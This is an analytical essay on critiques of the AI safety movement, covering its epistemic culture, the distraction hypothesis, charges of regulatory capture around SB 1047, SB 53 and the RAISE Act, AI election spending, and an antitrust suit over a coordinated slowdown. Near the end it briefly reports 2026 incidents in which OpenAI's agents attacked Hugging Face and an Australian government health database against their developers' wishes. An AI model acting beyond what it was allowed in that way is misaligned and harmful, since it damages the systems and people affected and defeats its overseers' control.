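Gebru and Torres wrote a history of ideas. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues asked how the people who hold these ideas became a community. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), they call it an "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They examined four of its activities: career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

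The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows the forum debates. Wanting to do good, the student takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading forum posts about making them safer. Eventually the student notices that the same community has guided most of these decisions and that it increasingly influences journalists and politicians.

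Ahmed described the process in more detail on a philosophy podcast, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. Members post research on the forums without peer review, and others build on it quickly because they think the matter is urgent. 80,000 Hours runs a job board sorted by cause, so readers who find the arguments convincing can immediately apply for a job. Forecasts turn beliefs about when AGI will arrive into figures that people can quote, and the community's own polling groups give the media figures for the share of the public that expects AI to kill everyone. Prizes, such as the contest for essays on Ord's book, bring in outsiders to work on questions the sponsor has chosen.

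Most of this is normal for an academic field. Climate scientists also have conferences, prizes and favourite textbooks, and nobody takes that as evidence about the climate. Ahmed largely accepts this. When asked whether AI safety distorts institutions such as think tanks and foundations, she answers that its members use them as they were designed to be used. But she worries about how easily the field gained influence over those institutions, and how seldom anyone asks its leading figures what the world stands to lose if they are wrong.

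The lack of peer review is a more specific weakness. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers avoided academia's problems by building their own intellectual community, but may also have given up some of its strengths. In a pilot study of ten papers, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. Ten papers with a single coder is very little evidence, but nine of the ten discussed their own limitations seriously, which does not suggest that the field is dogmatic.

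A study like Ahmed's can show how people came to share a belief and who helped them spread it, but not that the belief is false. To show that AI safety is unusual, it would have to compare it with another field, and the researchers deliberately left out parallel communities such as AI ethics. They also started from recipients of grants from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, which was bound to lead them to people close to effective altruism. Even so, Ahmed found that not all of her interviewees identified as effective altruists or believed in longtermism, and that most were "very earnest". She had seen a similar ambivalence in 2019, before the study, when acquaintances from the Bay Area wore effective altruism merchandise while telling her they only liked the community.

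### Which harms count

In September 2025 AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Berlin, published a milder version of the critique, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp 2025). Loi, Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously and agree that future people matter. They object to the longtermist calculation that even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any violation of a living person's rights. They write that work on present harms and work on future harms could support each other, but that "one framework is designed to override the other".

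This is a fair description of how a strict longtermist reasons, but the conflict does not depend on longtermism. When Max Tegmark was asked in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that extinction was not far off and that the other issues would no longer matter once everyone was dead. He put extinction first without mentioning future generations. Anyone who believes that AI might kill most people now alive will rank the risks similarly.

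AlgorithmWatch also complains of false precision. Estimates of when AGI will arrive rest on expert opinion, and nobody can check them against repeated trials. That is true, but anyone who sets the risk aside is also relying on an opinion about how likely it is. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a 2023 Nature editorial against talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It defends the ordinary principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before one can safely ignore it.

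AlgorithmWatch also makes an argument that should trouble longtermists on their own terms. Human rights violations can weaken democracies, which then cooperate badly and may fail to prevent a catastrophe. Longtermists may neglect this path to catastrophe because it is harder to model than a machine that escapes control. AlgorithmWatch acknowledges that it would take empirical research to show that they neglect it.

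The most detailed evidence on what AI safety researchers leave out comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. It counted a paper as safety research if the paper dealt mainly with aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. By that definition, safety grew from 0.5% of all papers to 6.4%. In 2025 it overtook ethics, with 1,282 papers to 1,213. In their abstracts, 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

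Part of this follows from the definitions, since the researchers told the models to classify most work on social bias as ethics. They acknowledge this and rely instead on measures that do not depend on the label. Some of their examples are hard to dismiss. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, and in one case the training that aligns a model with human preferences, harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These harms are side effects of safety measures, yet the papers framed them as problems of ethics.

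Silva and Oduro conclude that the omission is not accidental and attribute it to the eugenic origins that Gebru and Torres describe. Their data can't establish this, because they did not record how often ordinary machine learning papers mention race. If those papers rarely do, safety researchers may simply have picked up the habits of the field they trained in. Even among ethics papers, fewer than 2% named Black communities.

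Most safety researchers at the conferences study existing systems. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers in the count are about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave. Only 28 cover control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, the subjects behind most public warnings. Researchers may publish more of their work on catastrophic risks on forums and company websites, which the study did not cover.

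### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

The idea that talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms is often called the distraction hypothesis. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

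The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

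Warnings of extinction did what one would expect to fears of extinction. They raised the rating of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The distraction hypothesis predicts that they should also have lowered the ratings for immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
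| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted here because the researchers ran many tests. By convention, a P value below 0.05 counts as significant. Six of the seven effects are positive, but only one is significant: people who read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm. The seventh effect, a fall in perceived impact in the second experiment, came very close to significance. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, so chance is the more likely explanation, but a critic could reasonably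 ask for another experiment.

Participants in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Similarly, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a message test with 1,063 people, found that warnings about jobs and children had the most power to mobilise people, and that existential risk had the least in every demographic group. A message that moves so few people is unlikely to displace their other worries.

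Some defenders of AI safety have overstated what the experiments show. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, cites them as proof that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes announced the result online almost as flatly, but in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* she said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of attention to present ones. Her participants saw five headlines once, whereas newspaper readers have seen hundreds over several years. Participants could also rate every danger highly, but a foundation with a fixed budget or a legislature with a few weeks left in its session can spend more on one danger only by spending less on another. The experiments measure public concern and have no bearing on who receives grants.

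### Grants, papers and lawmakers' time

Ahmed believes that funding has shifted, and says in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that the view of AGI as the key to solving social problems attracts far more of it than work on the everyday harms of AI. AlgorithmWatch puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research at $336 million. But this spending displaced work on present harms only if that work would otherwise have received more money, and a donor who chooses causes as effective altruists do would probably have spent the money on malaria, farm animals or pandemics instead. Displacement is more plausible with public money. Ahmed mentions a pool of about $20 million from the US National Science Foundation for safety research, which the agency might have offered to somebody else.

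Ethics research hasn't shrunk, at least by the rough measure of conference papers. By Silva and Oduro's count, it grew from 318 papers in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, or from about 4.6% to 6% of the total. They write that ethics "did not retreat into its own venues". It might have grown faster without competition from safety, especially for students choosing a subject. Researchers who have chosen one field seldom collaborate with the other. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two.

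The figures do undermine one of AI safety's recruiting arguments. Ahmed recalls that when she began her research in 2022, 80,000 Hours described safety as the neglected field because everybody was working on ethics. Safety is no longer the neglected field at these conferences.

The charge is hardest to judge when it concerns lawmakers' time. Ahmed argues that fear of AI-designed weapons drew effort away from more ordinary regulation, and she cites President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which used emergency defence powers to monitor the most powerful models. But the same order also told federal agencies to deal with algorithmic discrimination in hiring, housing and criminal justice, so it addressed both sets of concerns.

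AI companies' own safety frameworks fit the critics' account better. Silva and Oduro report that most of them require a company to act if a model could help make biological weapons, carry out serious cyberattacks or escape control, but have no such requirement for racial discrimination. They name NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions. The companies might never have written rules about discrimination anyway. But rules about distant catastrophes burden them less for now, and this is one reason some critics suspect that the companies find AI safety useful.

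## The charge that safety rules protect the leading AI companies

Some critics accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to serve the firms those rules should restrain. Licences and compulsory tests could keep smaller rivals out of the market, and warnings of catastrophe could persuade customers and investors that the products are extraordinarily powerful. The leading companies could gain in both ways even if the people campaigning for AI safety are sincere.

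### Why a small company pays more

Some of the costs of obeying a law are about the same for a small company as for a large one. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to test its models and file reports, which costs $2 million a year. That is 20% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 million, perhaps more than its whole profit, but only 0.02% for one that takes in $10 billion. An investor might decide not to back the smaller company as a result.

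Legislators can remove most of this disadvantage by exempting small companies. If compliance costs C a year and the law covers only companies with revenue above T, no company has to spend more than C ÷ T of its revenue. With a threshold of $500 million, no company in the example would spend more than 0.4%. A company just above the threshold would spend 5% only if compliance cost $25 million a year. So a safety law could be a serious barrier or almost none, depending on where legislators set the threshold.

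Licensing threatens newcomers more than reporting duties do, because a company without a licence cannot operate. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate hearing that the government should create an agency to license the most capable models. OpenAI was already the best-known AI company and could expect to get a licence. Senator Richard Blumenthal later took up the idea. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, noted that Blumenthal's office had a fellow, funded by Open Philanthropy, who had come straight from a job at OpenAI.

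Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at Berkeley who studies how to hold AI developers to account, objects to licensing from the AI ethics side. Her research suggests outside audits as a different remedy. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), she and three colleagues looked at audits in finance, health and environmental regulation and argued that independent outsiders need a real part in checking AI systems. Established companies are well placed to satisfy a licensing agency that decides who may build a system. An outside auditor would instead check what a system does to people, whoever built it. But audits cost money, so they too could burden small firms unless somebody else pays.

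Companies can also influence rules by knowing more than the people who write them. *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, describes how lawmakers who lack expertise turn for help to the firms they want to regulate, and how those firms often end up writing the rules. This is plausible, but it applies equally to companies that want weak rules.

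### Baptists and bootleggers

The best-known version of the charge borrows an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who observed in 1983 that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had two kinds of supporter. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they closed their legal competitors for the day. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups, applied this idea to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His Baptists are people who truly believe that AI threatens humanity's existence. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from competition from start-ups and from open-source software, which anyone may use and modify.

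Andreessen thinks the "bootleggers", who stand to profit from regulation, usually win out over the "Baptists", who sincerely believe in it, because the Baptists are naive and the bootleggers are cynical. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to end the danger from banks that were "too big to fail", but the same banks are now much larger. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because banks can grow for many reasons and the largest of them lobbied against much of the act.

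He also blurs his own distinction between Baptists and bootleggers. He wrote that anyone who receives a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger too. One link he gave as evidence led to a project at Stanford. Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who annotated the essay, found that the project's researchers already worked for the university and had reported many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern. If a salary is enough to make someone a bootlegger, hardly any professional who studies AI can be a Baptist, and the same goes for investors who are paid to be optimistic.

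David Sacks made this accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. After Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, published an essay about his mixture of optimism and fear, Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks said the company was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Dario Amodei answered within about a week that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because they were among its most important customers, and that the California law it had supported exempted them.

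A supplier has reason to want its customers to prosper, but it may still want to stop them from becoming competitors. Most start-ups that buy access to Anthropic's models do not plan to train rival models. Sacks's argument applies only to the few that do.

### Danger as advertising

Andreessen also suggested why people who call AI dangerous keep building it. He quoted the mathematician John von Neumann on Robert Oppenheimer's regrets over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." On this view, an executive who says a product might end civilisation is boasting about its power.

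Critics of the technology industry had made similar complaints. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts companies' most inflated claims about a technology and turns them into warnings. Raji and three co-authors argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that policymakers often assumed AI systems worked as their makers claimed, when many failed at basic tasks. AI has become far more capable since then, so their argument is now a weaker reply to warnings about the most advanced models, though it is no weaker against a company selling a poor product.

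People who make this charge often cite OpenAI's release of GPT-2, an early language model. In February 2019 the company withheld the full version, saying that people might misuse it, for instance to write fake news. The decision brought OpenAI a lot of press coverage. It released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. A company that wanted attention would have acted this way, but so would a cautious one that was unsure of the danger.

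In 2026 the companies that warn about AI seemed to become less popular, and politicians warier of their help, which is not what one would expect if the warnings were good advertising. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that viral warnings of catastrophe from inside the industry, along with local opposition to data centres, had made it awkward for candidates to take the industry's money. In November voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Many of those voters were probably thinking of jobs or what would be built near their homes, so the warnings cannot fully explain the results.

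A narrower version of the hype theory could still be true. A warning that frightens voters might impress business customers and investors. A company that sells a tool for finding security flaws, for example, has an obvious reason to tell customers how dangerous the tool could be in the wrong hands. Researchers would need to measure how warnings affect sales or investment to show that this works, and they would also need evidence from inside the companies, such as internal messages, to show that companies issue warnings for that reason.

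### Which companies supported the laws

The barrier theory is easier to test, because companies have had to take positions on bills. If safety rules protect the leading companies, we would expect those companies to support the rules and small companies to bear the costs. Most of the evidence comes from three state bills.

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have exposed them to lawsuits if a model caused a catastrophe. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, as well as modified versions of such models if the modification itself cost more than $10 million.

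From the New World, a blog hostile to AI regulation, reproduces an account that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit rather than an AI company, "drafted the bill in all but name". By then, the group had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy. According to the same account, the group had influence because, when ChatGPT made politicians want to act, the groups that effective altruists funded were "the only ones who showed up". R Street describes a similar process, but here a donor-funded group supplied the expertise. The account is good evidence that effective altruist money influenced the bill, but poor evidence that AI companies did.

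Most of the large companies opposed Wiener's bill, though a company trying to shut out its rivals would have had reason to welcome it. OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the federal government, rather than the states, should regulate the risks of advanced AI. Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also objected. A year earlier Altman had asked for federal licences, which would have been a much heavier burden than the safety plans in Wiener's bill. OpenAI's preference for federal rules could explain the difference, but so could a company's ordinary wish to praise regulation while avoiding rules that would bind it.

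In July 2024 Anthropic asked for large changes to the bill. It wanted California to drop a proposed new agency and to punish companies for the harm they caused instead of enforcing detailed safety standards in advance. Wiener accepted many of the changes, and in August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Anthropic had helped to weaken the bill before giving it lukewarm approval. This fits capture in the broad sense, since a company was shaping a rule that would apply to itself, but not Sacks's version, in which Anthropic wants heavy rules that only it can afford.

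From the New World reports that nearly everyone outside effective altruism opposed the bill. The opponents it lists include the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun and the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi. But Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who founded modern AI, supported the bill, and so did Elon Musk, although it would have covered his own AI company. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

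Wiener tried again with SB 53, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and protects employees who report dangers. The strictest requirements apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million a year. Companies with less revenue that train such models have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. In August, OpenAI had urged Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they complied with federal or European ones.

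New York's RAISE Act had a similar purpose. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on training their most advanced models. Clark criticised that version because its fines might hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53, including the threshold of $500 million in revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version while asking for a federal law.

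| Bill | Companies with the main duties | Anthropic | OpenAI | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Sought changes, then cautiously favourable | Opposed | Google and Meta objected; Musk in favour |
| SB 53 (signed 2025) | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Endorsed | Asked California to accept compliance with other rules | Technology trade groups opposed |
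| RAISE Act (signed 2025) | At first by training cost; finally by revenue over $500 million | Clark criticised the first version; company welcomed the last | Welcomed the last version | Andreessen Horowitz opposed |

All three bills exempted ordinary start-ups from their main duties, so the barrier in the invented example hardly applies to them. Most of the burden falls on the companies that the laws supposedly protect. Clark's complaint about the RAISE Act is especially hard to reconcile with Sacks's theory, because a company that wanted to burden start-ups would not have asked a legislature to worry about them unless it expected the legislature to ignore the request.

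Critics have a better argument about indirect effects. Many small companies and university researchers build on free models from large developers such as Meta. Opponents of SB 1047 feared that these developers would stop giving models away if they might be liable for what others did with them. An exemption for small firms would not help those who relied on the free models. SB 1047 could also have covered a start-up that raised billions before it earned anything, because its first large model could have crossed the bill's threshold. The revenue thresholds in the later laws would spare such a company most duties until it had substantial sales.

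SB 53 could also favour Anthropic over its large rivals. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it pointed out that it and other leading developers already followed many of the practices the bill would require. Anthropic would therefore have to change little to comply, while any competitor that had been less careful would have to change more. But a company that adopted these practices because it believed in them would also want its rivals to adopt them, so Anthropic's support for the bill does not show whether it acted from conviction or for advantage.

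### Money in the 2026 elections

Political spending shows even more clearly that the leading companies are divided. In August 2025, donors including OpenAI president Greg Brockman and investors in AI launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give directly to candidates. It started with about $100 million and supports light regulation under a single national rulebook that would override state laws. Stan reported that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Its rival, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

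According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Amodei personally gave $1 million to Public First's network. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that the money not go towards elections. That condition restricts only Anthropic's gift, which could still free other money for elections.

*AI and Crypto's Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly* (Gil, 2026) gives two totals for the whole campaign, which differ with the method of counting. Transformer's tracker counted $72.3 million in spending by AI super PACs, including nearly $28 million from groups that want fewer rules. Molly White's Tech Influence Watch counted about $79 million, which Stan reports was spread over 68 seats in Congress. A separate analysis that Curi obtained in mid-October found that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on candidates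 who favour regulation. On these figures, supporters of regulation outspent its opponents on federal candidates, even though Leading the Future had begun with far more money.

The federal totals do not include money spent on state elections. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) described super PACs on both sides trying to influence those races too. Also, not all the money a group raises goes to advertisements. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank. Brockman had planned to give it another $25 million but withdrew the gift, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's employees, according to Curi.

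The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June, in which Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million on his behalf. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so it is hard to say which side's spending worked. Sledge calculated that the two networks spent $50.7 million on all the primaries, with more than two-fifths of it going to Bores's race. Afterwards they mostly avoided close races. The one large exception was Leading the Future, whose affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

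Andreessen's theory does not predict this pattern very well. He expected the heads of the leading companies to be the bootleggers, paying for regulation, but OpenAI's president joined him in funding a campaign against it. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the campaign as an attempt to block state rules and punish lawmakers who push them. That could also be regulatory capture, since a company can benefit from keeping rules weak, but people who complain of capture by safety advocates seldom count this as capture.

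Anthropic's money fits his theory better, since it comes from a leading company and supports stricter rules. Other donors to the same cause have less to gain from a barrier to competitors. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began to give after seeing what Leading the Future was doing. He remembered how the crypto industry had influenced candidates in 2024 and did not want politicians to be afraid to speak. Researchers at AI companies also gave, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, whose president was funding the other side. Some researchers own shares in their companies, but donating to this cause would be an odd way to raise the value of those shares. Eliosoff's gifts do support the claim that effective altruists help fund the politics of AI safety, and he was open about the connection.

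### The lawsuit over the slowdown

In September 2026, executives at four rival companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, called for slower AI development. On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in northern California. The subscribers allege that the companies illegally restrained competition by agreeing in public to slow down together, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, who they say would get less for their money.

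Most of the alleged coordination took place on 12 September. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Amodei published an essay that day urging the industry to cooperate on a slowdown, and that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis each replied in agreement within hours. Amodei anticipated the legal problem and asked the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman said OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption from antitrust law before starting work.

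The lawsuit complicates the usual defence of these executives, that they were asking for something against their own interest. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals. If all the leaders slow down together, none of them loses ground to the others, and each saves some of the enormous cost of the race. But a slowdown that bound only the four leaders would give outsiders time to catch up, so the leaders would have reason to want the government to impose it on everyone. Andreessen predicted this in 2023. Someone who thought the race was dangerous, and that no company could safely leave it on its own, would want the same thing.

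Amodei's public request for a waiver fits sincere concern somewhat better than a profit motive, since people who form a cartel for profit do not normally announce it and ask the government to supervise. But a public agreement can still be unlawful, and the plaintiffs have to show that there was an agreement, but not that the executives were insincere. American antitrust law generally allows companies to follow a competitor's lead if each decides for itself, and four public statements on one day could have come from an agreement or from separate decisions.

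The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, is himself afraid of AI and said it "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that his clients do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The companies did not immediately comment when the suit became public, and there appears to have been no ruling on the allegation so far.

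## The defence that motives do not settle the question

Sacks, Andreessen and Bass all ask what people gain by warning about AI. Defenders of AI safety dispute some of the details, but their main answer is that motives, good or bad, can't show whether AI is dangerous. They also argue that donors dominated the field because everyone else ignored it, that these donors give money away instead of investing it, and that people in the field disagree too much to be running a single campaign.

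### What the defenders have said

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, did not discuss motives when it replied to Sacks in November 2025. Roytburg reported that its spokesperson described its grants as "thoughtful nonpartisan work". The foundation writes that some people "mistakenly understood us to be broadly opposed to AI development" because most of its AI grants go towards reducing risks. In *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, and his colleague Emily Oehlsen call safety a kind of progress in itself and a precondition for more of it.

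Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, gave a different answer in November 2026, after two months of attacks from the Trump administration. He said in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety" and that global health gets much more of the money. But critics make the converse claim, that AI safety is effective altruism, which could be true even if most effective altruists worked on malaria.

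In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Peter Singer (2026) defends the movement's record, crediting its donors with giving $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives. He says he is "not an AI doomer", but he thinks effective altruists were right to warn a decade ago that AI would not necessarily do what people want. The lives saved are good evidence that effective altruists mean well, but they are not evidence about AI. Singer also makes the critics' mistake of judging people instead of their arguments when he writes that those who attack the movement "reveal more about themselves" than about their targets.

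### Where a warning comes from

Matthew Adelstein put the main argument most plainly. The fact that some wealthy people think AI is a serious risk "isn't an argument against it", he told Roytburg. He was accusing Sacks of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim true or false by where it came from. A roofer who says a roof leaks will profit from the repair, but the owner can still check the attic for a leak.

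Most people have no such way to check a claim about advanced AI. They have to rely on experts, so it is reasonable to ask who pays those experts. An invented example shows how much the answer should matter.

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new technology is dangerous, and a disinterested expert warns you about it. The expert had an 80% chance of giving this warning if the technology is dangerous and a 20% chance if it is harmless. Among 1,000 such technologies, 100 would be dangerous, and the expert would warn about 80 of those and 180 of the 900 harmless ones. Since 80 of the 260 warnings would be right, the warning should raise your estimate to about 31%.

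Next, suppose a foundation pays the expert, and this raises the chance of a false alarm from 0.2 to 0.6. The expert still warns about 80 dangerous technologies but now also about 540 harmless ones. Of these 620 warnings, 80 are right, so a warning should raise your belief to only about 13%. The table adds two more invented experts.

| Expert | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Belief after the warning (from 10%) |
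|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 0.8 | 0.2 | 31% |
| Funded to study the danger | 0.8 | 0.6 | 13% |
| Warns regardless of the facts | 0.8 | 0.8 | 10% |
| Loses money by warning | 0.4 | 0.05 | 47% |

The warning is much weaker evidence when the expert is funded, but it still raises your belief that the technology is dangerous. If the expert would give the same warning whatever the facts, your belief stays at 10%. It would fall below 10% only if the expert were more likely to warn about a harmless technology than a dangerous one, which would be strange to believe of anyone. Sacks can therefore cite the donors' money as a reason to discount what their grantees say, but not as a reason to think AI is safe.

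The false-alarm rate could be 0.6 without anyone lying, because a foundation that hires only people who are already worried will hear more false alarms from them. Nobody knows the real rate for AI safety. A critic could put it close to 0.8, in which case the funded warnings would provide almost no evidence.

Several weak warnings can add up if they are independent. Five funded experts who studied the question separately would raise your belief to about 32%, roughly as much as one disinterested expert would. If four of them repeated the first, your belief would stay at 13%. This matters because a politician may hear from five organisations that share a funder and perhaps read the same forums.

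Some people who warn about AI have lost or risked money by doing so, like the expert in the last row of the table. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. Such people may gain attention and later grants, and Kokotajlo later started a nonprofit, but few people would do this to get rich.

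Alexander, the blogger who in 2015 favoured keeping quiet about AI in public, also cites people with no company to promote. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. The survey is better evidence than statements from grantees, but it isn't fully independent of the donors, because it came from AI Impacts, a research group that Open Philanthropy has funded. Alexander also counts Geoffrey Hinton as unaffiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak about the danger.

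Alexander argues that AI executives did not invent their fears to sell products. He cites a 62-page discussion from October 2013 in which Dario Amodei debated AI safety strategy with Yudkowsky and others. Amodei did not work in the technology industry at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, so the discussion is strong evidence that he did not first raise the alarm to promote a company. But it also strongly supports critics who think a subculture is behind AI safety, because the transcript shows Amodei discussing strategy with Yudkowsky.

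The critics have interests too. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts from Twitter (now X) and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine became much more common just after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, to Andreessen Horowitz or to political groups that the AI industry supports. Johnston concludes that the accusation of running a paid campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

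His data show who spread the criticism, but they are weak evidence of coordination. A resignation post that was so widely read would provoke many people at once, and some of the accounts he found had no known tie to the industry. He accepts that the safety groups are well funded and that "any powerful interest group deserves skepticism". If a warning can be true even though grants fund the people giving it, so can a reassurance from a venture capitalist with investments at stake. Both the grants and the investments are reasons to look for evidence that does not depend on trusting the speaker.

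*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) offers some evidence of this kind. It revisits a 2022 debate, when language models could not reliably work out that two trophies plus another make three. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could do the sum, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. Anyone can check these results without knowing who pays either man. However, Alexander chose which predictions to discuss, and they concern how capable AI would become, which is only part of the argument that it is dangerous.

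The hacks of 2026 are more relevant evidence. Singer cites attacks by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and on an Australian government health database. Investigators can study how these happened, whatever they think of effective altruism. The attacks show that AI agents sometimes do serious things their developers did not want. They don't show that a more capable system would kill everyone. Anyone who believes that still needs an argument linking the attacks to that conclusion, but the argument can be examined too.

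### Neglect

Defenders say early funding was concentrated among effective altruists because hardly anyone else would pay. Effective altruists look for neglected problems, so one would expect to find many of them working on problems that others had declined to take up. Singer mentions people who committed to AI safety before ChatGPT's release, when the subject offered little prestige.

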